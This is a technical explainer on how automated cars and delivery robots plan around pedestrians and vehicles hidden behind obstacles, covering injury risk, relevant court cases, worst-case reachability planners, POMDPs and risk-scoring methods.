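Monfort and Mueller left out children under 16 because a vehicle's front strikes a shorter person higher on the body. Their curve therefore does not cover small children, who are the easiest to hide from view. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues included children in *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, a study of German crashes from 1999 to 2021 with 2,524 frontal collisions involving passenger vehicles. They found that children were at higher risk of injury than young adults, so the percentages in the table are probably too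 low for children.

Delivery and service robots are lighter and slower, but a child's head may be level with the robot's body. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports tests in which a 133 kg robot struck a child dummy on the head. The measured head forces were very low at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, but at 3.1 m/s, a jogging pace, they corresponded to a 14% probability of serious head injury. Passing a blind corner at walking pace softens any impact and also keeps the stopping distance fairly short. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes gently at 2 m/s² stops in about 1 m.

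### The legal rule about clear distance

Courts applied a version of the sight-limited speed long before automated driving. US lawyers call it the "assured clear distance ahead" rule, and some states have put it into statute. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers on country roads to "make sure you can stop within the distance you can see to be clear." Judge Gosnell (2024) quoted this instruction in *Mohammed Mashuk Miah v Doctor Hayley Jones & Anor*, a case about a man hit by a car on an unlit Welsh road after he got off a bus.

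The rule is easy to apply at a bend or the crest of a hill, where the hidden space is in the driver's own lane. The rule is ambiguous beside parked cars. If only the lane counts, a driver at 50 km/h with 100 m of empty road ahead complies easily. But if the driver must allow for a child running out from any gap between the cars, the clear distance ends at the next gap.

English courts have avoided the stricter reading by asking what a reasonably careful driver would do. In Gosnell's summary, the law requires precautions when such a driver would have noticed a real risk, but no extraordinary ones against a "mere possibility". The summary also cites a warning to judges not to let experts turn stopping distances into a fixed formula for judging a driver.

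The two standards conflicted in *Kite v Nolan*, a case described by Road Traffic Accident Law. A car travelling at about 15 mph (24 km/h) struck a five-year-old boy who ran out from between parked cars near an ice-cream van on a sunny day. The judge found that the driver could have avoided him only at less than 5 mph (8 km/h), and held that the driver was not negligent. The boy's appeal failed. In *MW v Wilkinson*, also described by Road Traffic Accident Law, a driver travelling at no more than 20 mph (32 km/h) was not liable for hitting a five-year-old who emerged from behind a parked car near a school. The American court in *Moseley v. Bailey* applied a general rule that a driver who obeys the rules of the road at a reasonable speed is not liable when a child darts out too suddenly for the driver to avoid hitting them.

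The safe speed is lower when there are visible signs that someone might run out. In *Paramasivan v Wicks*, as reported by Road Traffic Accident Law, a driver travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) hit a 13-year-old boy who ran out between two parked cars. The court held that the driver should have noticed a gathering of children and slowed to about 15 mph, although it put 75% of the responsibility on the child.

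Drivers have faced a stricter rule at marked crossings. Commercial Motor, a British trade magazine, describes a 1962 case in which a woman ran onto a crossing when a car was about 15 yards (14 m) away at 25 mph. The court held that drivers had an absolute duty to approach slowly enough to let anyone on the crossing pass. With braking at 7 m/s², a driver who took a second to react would have needed about 20 m to stop, while a system that reacted in 0.3 seconds would have stopped in time, after about 12 m.

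These judgments concern what one person could reasonably do. A developer sets the speed for a whole fleet in advance and can calculate the sight-limited speed at every gap, so the developer can much less easily claim that nobody would have thought of the danger.

### A street lined with parked cars

Graubohm and colleagues simulated what happens if an automated vehicle always obeys such a limit. The 2.1 m wide vehicle drove along a narrow street with a 30 km/h speed limit. Oncoming traffic forced it to pass three parked recreational vehicles with a gap of only 0.325 m. In the main run, they assumed a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a one-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s². In a more extreme run, they assumed very slow reactions, black ice and people sprinting into the road.

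| | No allowance for hidden pedestrians | Main assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated limit | – | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing the parked vehicles | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

Under the main assumptions, the vehicle slowed to less than walking pace at each of the three parked vehicles. Even with a wider gap of 1 m to a single recreational vehicle on a 50 km/h road, the car had to start slowing about 20 m before it, and the safe speed still fell briefly below 1 m/s.

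Graubohm and colleagues acknowledge that recreational vehicles are an especially bad case. A roof sensor can often see over the bonnet of an ordinary car, though the taller part of the car may still hide a small child.

The best argument for accepting the delay is that it is small compared with the injury it might prevent. Under the main assumptions, slowing down added about 12 seconds over roughly 140 m. A passenger would hardly notice that on a journey with one such street, and an automated car can apply the same caution at every gap. Simulations also show the benefit of slowing when a pedestrian is hidden from view. The planner in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) cut the car's speed by 65% before a gap between two parked cars, then stopped for the pedestrian who came out. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), a baseline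 planner slowed only to steer round the occluder, sped up again and narrowly missed a hidden pedestrian. The successful stop was an easy test, however, because the pedestrian walked at 0.84 m/s, the highest speed the planner allowed for and less than a third of a child's running speed.

At the average passing speed of 2.86 m/s, driving a kilometre of continuously occluded street would take almost six minutes, compared with two at the speed limit, and everyone stuck behind would lose the same time. Some drivers would probably overtake, which on a narrow street means using the oncoming lane and passing the same hidden spaces at a higher speed. The simulated vehicle also braked hard to a near standstill before each occluder, and a driver following closely might not expect that when the road ahead is empty. Slowing more gently would reduce the risk of a rear-end collision but lengthen the delay.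 Graubohm and colleagues expect the effect on traffic flow to be unacceptable.

Even with this caution, some collisions are unavoidable. Children can run, ride bicycles or jump out of a parked car's door, and the main assumptions allow for none of these. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, calculated that a car would have to stay below 1 m/s, even with a gap of 5 m, to allow for the fastest possible human, and rejected this as "too defensive".

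Graubohm and colleagues note that even prudent human drivers do not usually slow to a crawl beside parked cars, but give no measurements. *Advancing Vision Zero*, by the driverless taxi company Waymo, reports over a million speed observations in Phoenix and San Francisco, in which 33% to 49% of drivers were speeding, depending on the type of road. These figures suggest that an automated car creeping past parked vehicles would be far slower than the traffic around it, although they cover ordinary surface streets and don't show whether people slow down where their view is blocked.

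Graubohm and colleagues propose that cities could remove roadside places where people can be hidden, or that the public could openly agree that some of these collisions will continue. They argue that developers should not make that choice alone.

A vehicle can also slow down only partly. In the earlier example with 5 m of clear distance and a 0.3-second reaction, approaching at 25 km/h instead of 30 km/h cuts the impact speed from 21 to 10 km/h. Driving the whole 140 m street at the lower speed takes a little over 3 seconds longer. A system that takes one second to react benefits much less from the same reduction, because it would still hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h.

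## Planning for every hidden road user that could be there

The calculations for parked cars considered one pedestrian stepping out at one known place, but a car nearing a junction may face several hidden areas at once. Some of these areas could contain another car doing 50 km/h, and their shapes change as the approaching car moves. Worst-case planning covers all of them with a single check, which the car repeats several times a second. The planner calculates every place a hidden road user could reach in the next few seconds, and the car drives on only if it would still have a way to stay clear of all those places.

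The check relies on the reachable set, which is all the positions and speeds a road user could have at a future time, given limits on how it can move. Computing these sets is called reachability analysis. The analysis doesn't account for how likely a road user is to be there, so a hidden car that turns up once in ten thousand trips counts the same as one that turns up every day.

### The basic method

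Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, applied reachability analysis to vehicles hidden at junctions. Their planner needs a map of the lanes, the car's position on it and the outline of the field of view. Every 0.1 seconds it goes through these steps:

1. Find where the outline of the field of view cuts across a lane. Ignore lanes that never meet the car's route, lanes whose traffic is driving out of view, and lanes without right of way.
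2. Place a phantom agent at each remaining edge. A phantom agent is a hypothetical hidden road user that a planner inserts into its model of the scene so as to plan for it. Here it may have any speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit and any heading within 22.5 degrees of the lane's direction.
3. Compute the phantom agent's reachable set for every moment until the car could have stopped.
4. Take the trajectory the car would like to follow for the next 0.1 seconds and add a fail-safe manoeuvre, which is a braking or evasive plan kept available in case a hidden road user appears. In this planner, the car brakes at 4 m/s².
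5. If the combined trajectory stays clear of every reachable set, drive the first 0.1 seconds of it. If not, lower the acceleration and check again. If no version passes, carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre that passed last time.

As long as the car starts in a safe state, it always has a manoeuvre available that has already passed the check. One phantom agent per edge is enough, because a vehicle further back could not arrive sooner.

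Two limits determine the reachable set. Tyre grip restricts acceleration to about 10 m/s² in any direction, so a vehicle that starts at position $s_0$ with velocity $v_0$ must be inside a circle with centre and radius

$$c(t) = s_0 + v_0 t, \qquad r(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} a_{\max} t^2$$

after time $t$. After one second the radius is 5 m. The speed and heading are unknown, so the planner draws a polygon large enough to contain the circles for every allowed combination. The other limit is the road: the vehicle follows its lane and does not go faster than 110% of the speed limit. The reachable set is the overlap of the two areas. The polygons are deliberately a little too large, and each covers a whole time step, so a fast car cannot slip through between two checks.

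The strength of the fail-safe braking affects how cautiously the car drives even when no hidden road user appears. In the tests by Orzechowski and colleagues, the car's target speed was 9 m/s. On a road with a limit of 14 m/s, the hypothetical hidden road user could travel at up to 15.4 m/s.

| Fail-safe braking | Time to stop from 9 m/s | Distance the phantom agent covers in that time |
|---|---|---|
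| 2 m/s² | 4.5 s | 69 m |
| 4 m/s² | 2.25 s | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1.1 s | 17 m |

Gentle braking is more comfortable on the rare occasions when the car needs the manoeuvre, but it makes the reachable set so long that the planner rejects many more trajectories. The chosen deceleration of 4 m/s² is half of what the car could manage on dry asphalt.

A full stop is a safe way to end the manoeuvre only while the car is in its own lane. Once the car has begun to cross or merge with other traffic, stopping may leave it in another road user's path, so the planner must instead ensure that the gap is large enough.

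Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method at three simulated junctions, using a sensor that detected everything in view within 50 m. At a T-junction, a container hid one arm of the main road until the car was about 2 m from it. A planner that accounted only for visible vehicles kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then braked fully when the sensor detected an approaching car. This was too late to avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. The worst-case planner slowed down on the approach and stopped to give way. If no car had been coming, it could have merged after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h). At a crossroads with a building on the corner, the worst-case planner slowed sharply and then drove through.

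### Where the extra caution comes from

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that the car will crawl or not move at all. According to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), allowing for hidden objects without further assumptions about them produces "over defensive, non natural driving".

Some of the slowing is necessary because a car may be coming, but the basic method also slows when there is no danger. In the third test by Orzechowski and colleagues, a passing car briefly hid a lane that had just been partly visible. The planner kept no record of the earlier view, so it placed a phantom agent at the new edge of its view and slowed more than it had without the passing car.

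The method also makes too little use of what the car will see next. It requires a single fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids every possible hidden vehicle. A human driver edging out of a side road does not need one, because they can wait to see what comes and then decide whether to brake or go.

### Treating the hidden driver as a pursuer

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) takes the car's later reactions into account. It models the situation as a game in which a hidden pursuer knows exactly where the car is and tries to hit it. A plan that avoids this pursuer also avoids any real driver, who isn't trying to hit the car, as long as that driver has the same limits on speed and acceleration.

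The game has two phases. While the pursuer is hidden, the car learns nothing about them and has to commit to a trajectory. Once the pursuer comes into view, the car can respond to each move. Safety therefore depends on what the pursuer can achieve before the car sees them, and Zhang and Fisac describe this with two sets. The forward hidden set $H(t)$ contains every state the pursuer could have reached by time $t$ without coming into view. The danger zone $D(t)$ contains every state from which the pursuer could force a collision, whatever the car did. They prove that the car can stay safe if and only if it has a trajectory that avoids the other obstacles and satisfies

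$$H(t) \cap D(t) = \emptyset$$

at every moment.

The danger zone is smaller than the set of places the basic method has to avoid. Suppose a car is approaching a junction and can either brake before it or accelerate through it. Braking avoids some hidden cars and accelerating avoids others. A pursuer is in the danger zone only if neither action would avoid it. The car can wait to choose until it sees what is coming, since only one of the possible futures will happen.

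The theorem is exact, but computing the danger zone exactly is usually too slow for a moving car. The prototype checks only a few evasive manoeuvres, so its danger zone can be too large but never too small. It also plans strategically against only one hidden road user at a time and avoids the full reachable sets of any others.

Zhang and Fisac used the driving simulator CARLA to compare this planner with a baseline that avoids the whole reachable set. In one test, the car approached a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. When a hidden car came into view with the junction 8 m away, the planner accelerated through the junction ahead of it. When the hidden car appeared earlier, with the junction 15 m away, accelerating would have been dangerous, so the planner stopped, let it pass and then continued. The baseline planner always froze before the junction.

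In another test, the car was following a truck at 12 m/s on a two-way road. Under the planner's control, it dropped back to see more of the oncoming lane, pulled out, and held its speed so that it could still return behind the truck. In one run it overtook the truck, and in the other it detected an oncoming car sooner and pulled back in. The baseline stayed behind the truck throughout. Oncoming traffic could travel at up to 20 m/s, so a phantom agent's reachable set grew by 150 m over the 7.5-second planning horizon.

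The new planner also drove over a blind summit faster than the baseline. Zhang and Fisac present these results as speed profiles from a few runs, without average journey times. Worst-case planners do not always freeze, since the one by Orzechowski and colleagues got through its junctions. Whether the car freezes depends on how much it can see from the stop line and how far ahead the planner requires a clear path.

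Later work with recorded traffic also suggests that the car's reactions matter. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) searched eight scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for the hidden vehicle that would be most dangerous even after the car's best response. In six scenes, they found a hidden vehicle that would hit the car if it stayed on its planned path, but the car could avoid the collision each time by responding. In the other two, they found no legal path that led to a collision. They searched a limited number of paths, so they cannot rule out a worse one.

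### A robot that can always stop

A delivery robot on a pavement usually has no lanes to plan with, and a pedestrian may come round a corner in any direction. *OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for this case that uses model predictive control. The robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with new sensor data.

The planner finds the edges of hidden areas from jumps in the lidar data. If one beam travels 2 m and its neighbour 8 m, the first has hit the corner of something, and a person could emerge anywhere along the line between the two reflections. The planner assumes only that this person moves no faster than a maximum speed $v$. After $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$, they could be anywhere within a distance $v k \Delta t$ of the line. This area has straight sides and rounded ends, like a capsule, and grows with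 each step. The robot must stay outside the capsule at each step of its plan, and every plan must end with the robot standing still. It rarely has to stop, because each new plan moves the stop further ahead.

Firoozi and colleagues prove that the planner is recursively feasible, meaning that if a plan satisfying all the constraints exists at the start, one exists at every later step too. For example, after the robot carries out the first step of a ten-step plan that ends in a stop, the nine remaining steps, followed by one step of standing still, make a new ten-step plan.

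The nine old steps must still be safe, and they are, because new information can only shrink the set of places where somebody might be at a given moment. Anyone hidden must be somewhere that both the latest scan and the previous prediction allow. If the robot worked out at 12:00:00 that nobody could be at a certain spot at 12:00:05, that is still true at 12:00:01.

The extra step of standing still needs a special rule, because by then a capsule may have grown over the place where the robot has stopped. The planner uses the constraint

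$$\lVert z_k - z_{k-1} \rVert \, g(z_k) \le 0$$

where $z_k$ is the robot's state at step $k$ and $g$ is positive when the robot is too close to somebody. A stationary robot always satisfies it, because the first factor is then zero. Firoozi and colleagues justify this by arguing that a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car is unlikely to suffer a major injury and would be at fault.

The proof therefore guarantees that the robot will always have an acceptable plan, and that it will be stationary in any collision with somebody who keeps to the assumed speed. It does not guarantee that the robot will get anywhere, since standing still forever satisfies every constraint. It also does not protect a robot that has stopped on a road in front of a lorry. Zhang and Fisac had already criticised this type of guarantee, called passive safety, as weak because other road users may be unable to avoid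 the stopped vehicle.

The proof combines each scan with the previous prediction, but the published algorithm builds its capsules from the latest scan alone. As the robot moves, an area that earlier scans showed to be empty can become hidden, and the new capsule may then block a plan that the proof counts as safe. The robot model used in the tests also lets the planner set the speed directly, so stopping takes no braking distance. This makes little difference for a small robot at 2 m/s or less, but one simulation allowed 10 m/s, and a real vehicle braking at 5 m/s² would need 10 m to stop from that speed.

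In the physical tests, a small TurtleBot robot with a lidar had to turn a corner while a second robot approached from the other side. It cut the corner and collided with the other robot when using a standard predictive controller, but with the new planner it swung wide, saw the other robot in time and avoided it. In a simulation with several obstacles, the new planner took 0.037 seconds on average to plan, compared with 0.023 for the standard controller. Its longest planning time was 0.061 seconds, which is fast enough for a robot that plans ten times a second.

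When Firoozi and colleagues raised the assumed speed of hidden people from 0.3 to 0.6 m/s, the simulated robot kept further from corners. But 0.6 m/s is still well below walking pace. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the capsules would grow by 1.6 m over the one-second plan. The corridor in the corner simulation was only 1 m wide, so the robot would have had little room to swing wide and would probably have had to round the corner very slowly.

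### Remembering which places were empty

*Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) adds a record of earlier views. Its planner keeps a set of all the states a hidden road user could be in and updates it with every observation. It models each hidden road user as a point, which can fit into any hidden space. A planner that considered only spaces large enough for a car could overlook a cyclist.

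Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, writes the update as

$$P_i = \{x \in R(P_{i-1}) \mid \mathrm{proj}(x) \notin \mathrm{FOV}_i\}$$

Here $P_{i-1}$ is the previous set of possible hidden states, and $R(P_{i-1})$ is the set of all states reachable from it in the time since the last update. The planner then removes every state $x$ whose ground position $\mathrm{proj}(x)$ is inside the current field of view, because any visible road user is already on the list of detected objects. The remaining states form the new set of possible hidden states.

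Suppose a delivery robot is waiting to cross a one-way lane, which will take it 2.5 seconds. Cars approach from the left at up to 15 m/s. At first the robot can see 60 m of empty lane, but then a few people walk up to the kerb and block its view beyond 20 m.

Without memory, the robot has to assume that a car is just past the 20 m mark and could arrive in 1.3 seconds, so it cannot leave until the people move. With memory, it has a record that the nearest possible car was 60 m away when the people blocked its view. One second later, that car is at least 45 m away and needs at least 3 more seconds to arrive.

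| Time since the view closed | Nearest possible car, without memory | Earliest arrival | Nearest possible car, with memory | Earliest arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m | 1.3 s | 60 m | 4.0 s |
| 1 s | 20 m | 1.3 s | 45 m | 3.0 s |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.3 s | 30 m | 2.0 s |
| 3 s | 20 m | 1.3 s | 20 m | 1.3 s |

The robot can set off safely at any time in the first 1.5 seconds. After about 2.7 seconds, a car could have driven up to the edge of the visible stretch, so the earlier view no longer helps.

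The result holds only if there is no other way into the lane. If a driveway joined the lane 30 m away and the robot had never seen into it, a car could have been waiting there all along. The planner would have to account for that possible car from the start, and would let the robot cross much less often.

Gaspar Sanchez and colleagues report that this reasoning significantly shortened the time to cross simulated junctions from CommonRoad, a public set of driving scenarios, with no loss of safety. They gave the planner perfect data. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Sequential Reasoning about Hidden Objects in Traffic*, still described testing with real sensor data as a goal.

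Theunisse later adapted the method for a small wheeled robot with a lidar and allowed for errors in sensing, positioning and steering. He argues that the original algorithm would have been unsafe on a real robot because it ignored these errors. In his experiments, remembering earlier views cut the time to get through an intersection by 2.2 seconds.

The benefit of remembering earlier frames varies from scene to scene. Tan and colleagues measured it by sampling possible hidden road users and checking whether each could have stayed out of sight until now. Extending the memory from 1 frame to 20 ruled out 18% of the hidden vehicles and 22% of the hidden pedestrians, averaged over their eight scenes. Unlike the set-based methods, this test cannot prove that an area is empty, because a hidden road user could be in a state that was not sampled.

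A planner can also track the possible speeds of hidden road users. A car that has stayed hidden behind a slow lorry for several seconds must be slow, but a planner that tracks only positions must allow for it travelling at the maximum speed. Theunisse nevertheless chose to track only positions, because the speed-tracking method he considered assumes that vehicles follow the centre line of their lane and could wrongly rule out a motorcycle near the edge.

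### Expecting an empty road while preparing for a blocked one

Many designers separate safety from ordinary driving by adding a safety filter. The filter monitors the main planner, lets it drive while a fail-safe manoeuvre is available, and takes over when the planner's next action would leave none. Engineers can then replace the main planner, even with a learned one, without repeating the safety proof. However, a planner that does not account for the filter will drive at full speed towards a hidden area until the filter brakes hard.

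*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* proposes a planner that applies the same safety check several seconds in advance. It builds a tree of possible trajectories, each made of several short segments, and keeps a segment only if it meets two conditions. The "hope" condition is that the car avoids all visible traffic if that traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The "prepare" condition is that, from the end of the segment, the car still has a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids every place a visible or hidden road user could reach.

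The planner chooses the remaining trajectory with the lowest penalty, which rises with jerky driving and departures from the target speed. It calculates the penalty assuming that nobody will appear, so a rare worst case doesn't dominate the choice. If no trajectory remains, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

The test is a single lane over the crest of a hill. The car starts at 14 m/s and would like to do 15 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the distance it can see falls from 50 m to 15 m as it nears the crest. From 15 m/s it would need 25.5 m to stop. With $D$ = 15 m, the sight-limited speed is

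$$\sqrt{(5 \times 0.2)^2 + 2 \times 5 \times 15} - 5 \times 0.2 \approx 11.3 \text{ m/s}$$

so the car has to lose almost 4 m/s before the crest. Every 0.2 seconds the planner builds a five-level tree that looks 5 seconds ahead. It tries 128 actions from each branch and sorts the results into 32 speed ranges, keeping only the cheapest trajectory in each.

The paper compares three versions of the planner, with the road beyond the crest either empty or blocked by a stationary car. The version that ignored hidden vehicles stayed close to 15 m/s and could not stop in time for the stationary car. The version with a safety filter drove normally for 2 seconds and then braked hard, even when the road was empty. It stopped just in time for the stationary car, but on the empty road it accelerated again and soon triggered the filter a second time. The full method slowed early and smoothly, never triggered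 the filter, and also stopped in time.

This removes the sudden braking, but the vehicle still has to slow down, because every version that can stop for the hidden car must cross the crest at about 11 m/s. The paper plots speed and acceleration but does not report how much time the new planner saves.

### How much caution remains

These results answer part of the objection by showing that worst-case planners don't have to freeze at a junction, discard recent observations of a lane or brake hard at every crest. But the studies mostly compare their planners with more cautious or less smooth ones. None of these comparisons shows that the improved planners drive at a speed other road users would find normal.

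The gains are also smallest where pedestrians are most at risk. On a street lined with parked cars, remembering earlier views can't rule out a child who was behind a van before the car arrived. Planning to react once the child appears doesn't allow a higher speed either, because the calculated speed limits already assume that the car brakes as soon as it can, so the car would still have to crawl past the narrowest gaps.

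Orzechowski and colleagues accept this drawback, arguing that developers should prove a car safe first and improve comfort and traffic flow afterwards. They expect cautious driving in the early years to help win legal approval and users' trust. Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Share the Unseen*, warn that overly conservative driving can impede traffic and even reduce safety. Both may be right if the delay tempts other drivers to overtake. A developer who wants the car to go faster has to plan for fewer of the things hidden road users might do, or accept some probability of hitting one.

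### What the proofs leave out

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* assumes that the system correctly detects and tracks every object in the car's line of sight. It therefore does not cover recognition failures such as the one in Tempe, or cases where a detector occasionally misses even a fully visible pedestrian.

Memory can make a missed detection more dangerous. Suppose that, in the crossing example, the robot fails to detect a cyclist 25 m away just before the people at the kerb block the robot's view. The planner marks the whole 60 m as empty. A second later it still treats the road as clear for 45 m, and may send the robot out in front of the cyclist. A planner without memory would have assumed that somebody was in the hidden area and waited.

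Nyberg and colleagues make a form of the same assumption, that any space the system detects as free really is free. They suggest adding a safety margin to range measurements, so that the planner counts a place as free only when the evidence leaves no doubt. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* proposes a similar margin for future work, but notes that the guarantee would hold only if the margin were large enough to cover every error.

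Theunisse shows what choosing such a margin involves. He builds the field of view directly from lidar points, so it does not depend on recognising objects. But the lidar measures distances and angles with some error, and the distance error grows quickly when a beam strikes a surface at a shallow angle. The robot also moves during each scan, estimates its own position imperfectly, and uses the result after a delay. Theunisse models the main errors as probability distributions and lets the user choose how much of each distribution to cover. Errors in the field of view limited the robot's performance most. A wider margin covers more of these errors but treats more of the road as hidden, so the robot drives more cautiously. Because any margin leaves out some rare errors, the guarantee on a real robot holds only with a certain probability.

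The proofs also rely on assumptions about how hidden road users behave. The method by Orzechowski and colleagues ignores hidden lanes without right of way, so it offers no protection from a driver who fails to give way at a blind corner. In the crossing example, a car doing 20 m/s instead of 15 could be 40 m away one second after the view was blocked. If the robot set off then, the car would reach it 2 seconds later, half a second before it finished crossing. The guarantee in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* likewise covers only hidden road users who obey the traffic rules. Reachability analysis cannot determine how much rule-breaking a planner should allow for.

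Finally, the car must be able to carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre as planned. On a winter road that limits braking to 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 9 m/s would grow from about 10 m to more than 40 m, and the car would slide into space that the planner had not checked.

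## Weighing the probability that someone is hidden

A robot or vehicle can estimate how likely someone is to be hidden and how badly a collision would hurt them, instead of planning for the worst case. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* notes that automotive standards define risk similarly, as a probability of harm that depends on both the likelihood and severity of an event.

In the earlier example with 5 m of clear distance and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car approaching at 40 km/h had a 25% chance of seriously injuring or killing someone who stepped out. If someone steps out at that moment once in 100,000 passes, the expected harm is 2.5 serious or fatal injuries per million passes. At 30 km/h it is 0.8, and at 23 km/h or less the car stops in time. A planner with a limit of one such injury per million passes could drive at 30 km/h. A worst-case planner would slow to 23 km/h even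 if someone stepped out only once in a billion passes.

### A blind junction as a decision problem

A car approaching a junction sees more as it moves, so it can revise its speed along the way. The standard model for such a series of choices is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. "Partially observable" means the car cannot measure the whole state.

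*PORCA* (2018), which plans a car's speed among pedestrians, writes a POMDP as a list of seven parts, $(S, A, Z, T, O, R, b_0)$. For a car nearing a junction where a wall hides the road on the left, they could be:

- $S$, the states: the car's own position and speed, whether another car is hidden on the left, and if so where it is and how fast it is going.
- $A$, the actions: brake, hold speed or accelerate.
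- $Z$, the observations: "car at 20 m", for example, or "nothing in view".
- $T$, the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- $O$, the probability of each observation in each state. A car fully behind the wall always gives "nothing in view".
- $R$, the reward: perhaps −1 for each second of delay and −100,000 for a collision.
- $b_0$, the initial belief, which gives every state a probability before the car has seen anything.

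After each action $a$ and observation $z$, the planner updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto O(s', a, z) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where everyone has moved, and $O$ then raises the probability of states that fit the new observation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car is somewhere on the last 60 m of the hidden road, with every position equally likely. The automated car creeps forward until it can see half of that stretch, and nothing is there. If the hidden car's movement in the meantime is ignored, the probability that it exists falls to

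$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%$$

Solving the POMDP means finding the policy, a rule that gives an action for every belief, with the highest expected total reward. Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun (2017) model crossing a junction as a POMDP in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*. Because the policy also covers later beliefs, it can have the vehicle creep forward for a better view, even though this takes time.

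Zhang and Fisac, whose pursuit game also accounts for what the car will see later, acknowledge that POMDPs can produce less cautious driving than worst-case methods, but point out that POMDPs don't guarantee safety. With the rewards above, a car following the best policy takes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision to save one second. Whoever sets the collision penalty therefore decides how much risk the car takes, perhaps without ever stating it as a probability.

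### Why solving one is costly

*DESPOT* (2016), which describes a widely used planning algorithm of the same name, gives two reasons why POMDPs are hard to solve. First, the number of states grows quickly with the number of things the car doesn't know. If a hidden car could be in any of 60 positions and moving at any of 16 speeds, it has 960 possible states, and two such cars have 921,600 possible combined states. Second, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With 3 actions and 10 observations at each step, there are 30 possible histories after one step, about 24 million after five and about 590 trillion after ten.

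Designers therefore simplify the problem. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) lists the usual ways to do this for driving, which include planning only a short time ahead, limiting the car to a few actions and ruling out illegal ones. PORCA uses a conventional path planner to choose the route and uses the POMDP only to choose the speed.

DESPOT samples a limited number of possible futures and searches only those. The search tree keeps only the observations that occur in at least one sampled future, as *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020) explains. This works well for common events but badly for rare ones. Suppose a child runs out in 1 of every 10,000 futures and the planner samples 500. The chance that no sample includes the child is

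$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{500} \approx 95\%$$

When none of the 500 samples includes a child, the planner behaves as if no child could be there. When one sample does, the planner treats the probability of a child as 1 in 500, which is twenty times too high. The car would usually ignore the parked van but occasionally brake for it without any visible reason.

A designer can reduce this problem with importance sampling. The planner samples dangerous futures much more often than they occur, then gives each one less weight to compensate. The designer must know in advance which futures are dangerous, and still needs a figure for how often they occur.

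### Scoring the harm to a phantom agent

Other planners place phantom agents in hidden areas and score each candidate trajectory by the danger it poses to them, rather than searching a tree of beliefs. An early example, *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2018), uses the road layout to estimate the risk from unseen vehicles. In simulations of real junction layouts, the method's collision rate was about a fifth of a baseline's.

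In *Toward Safer Autonomous Vehicles*, Trauth, Moller and Betz (2023) of the Technical University of Munich develop this approach by estimating the harm a car could do to hidden pedestrians and letting the user set a maximum. Their planner also limits speed in uncertain situations and can steer the car to where its sensors have a better view.

Moller, Trauth and Betz (2024), in *Overcoming Blind Spots*, extended the idea to hidden cyclists and vehicles, with a software module that checks the trajectories another planner proposes. It first computes which areas are hidden and ignores any too small to hold a road user. Behind parked vehicles and round bends it places phantom pedestrians, who walk straight across the car's path. Behind moving vehicles it places phantom cyclists or cars, which follow their lanes at permitted speeds. For each trajectory $\xi$ the module then calculates the risk

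$$R(\xi) = \max\big(p(\xi)\, H(\xi)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of colliding with a phantom agent and $H$ is the harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability of a serious injury from the speed and angle of impact, with higher values for people outside a vehicle. The module rejects any trajectory that exceeds a chosen limit on risk, harm or collision probability.

Users can also limit how hard the car would have to brake to avoid the phantom agent, or how close it may come. Moller and colleagues tested several such limits on simulated versions of real streets, with somebody actually emerging from the hidden area:

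| Scene | Limit | Lowest speed | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, cyclist behind a car | None | 4.4 m/s | Yes |
| | Braking at most 20% of maximum | 2.2 m/s | Yes |
| | Braking at most 10% of maximum | 3.1 m/s | No |
| | At least 1 m from phantom agent | 4.1 m/s | Yes |
| | At least 2 m from phantom agent | 3.6 m/s | No |
| Road with parked vehicles | None | 4.9 m/s | Yes |
| | Braking at most 30% of maximum | 3.0 m/s | Yes |
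| | Braking at most 20% of maximum | 1.6 m/s | No |
| | Harm at most 0.2 | 3.8 m/s | Yes |
| | Harm at most 0.1 | 0.7 m/s | No |

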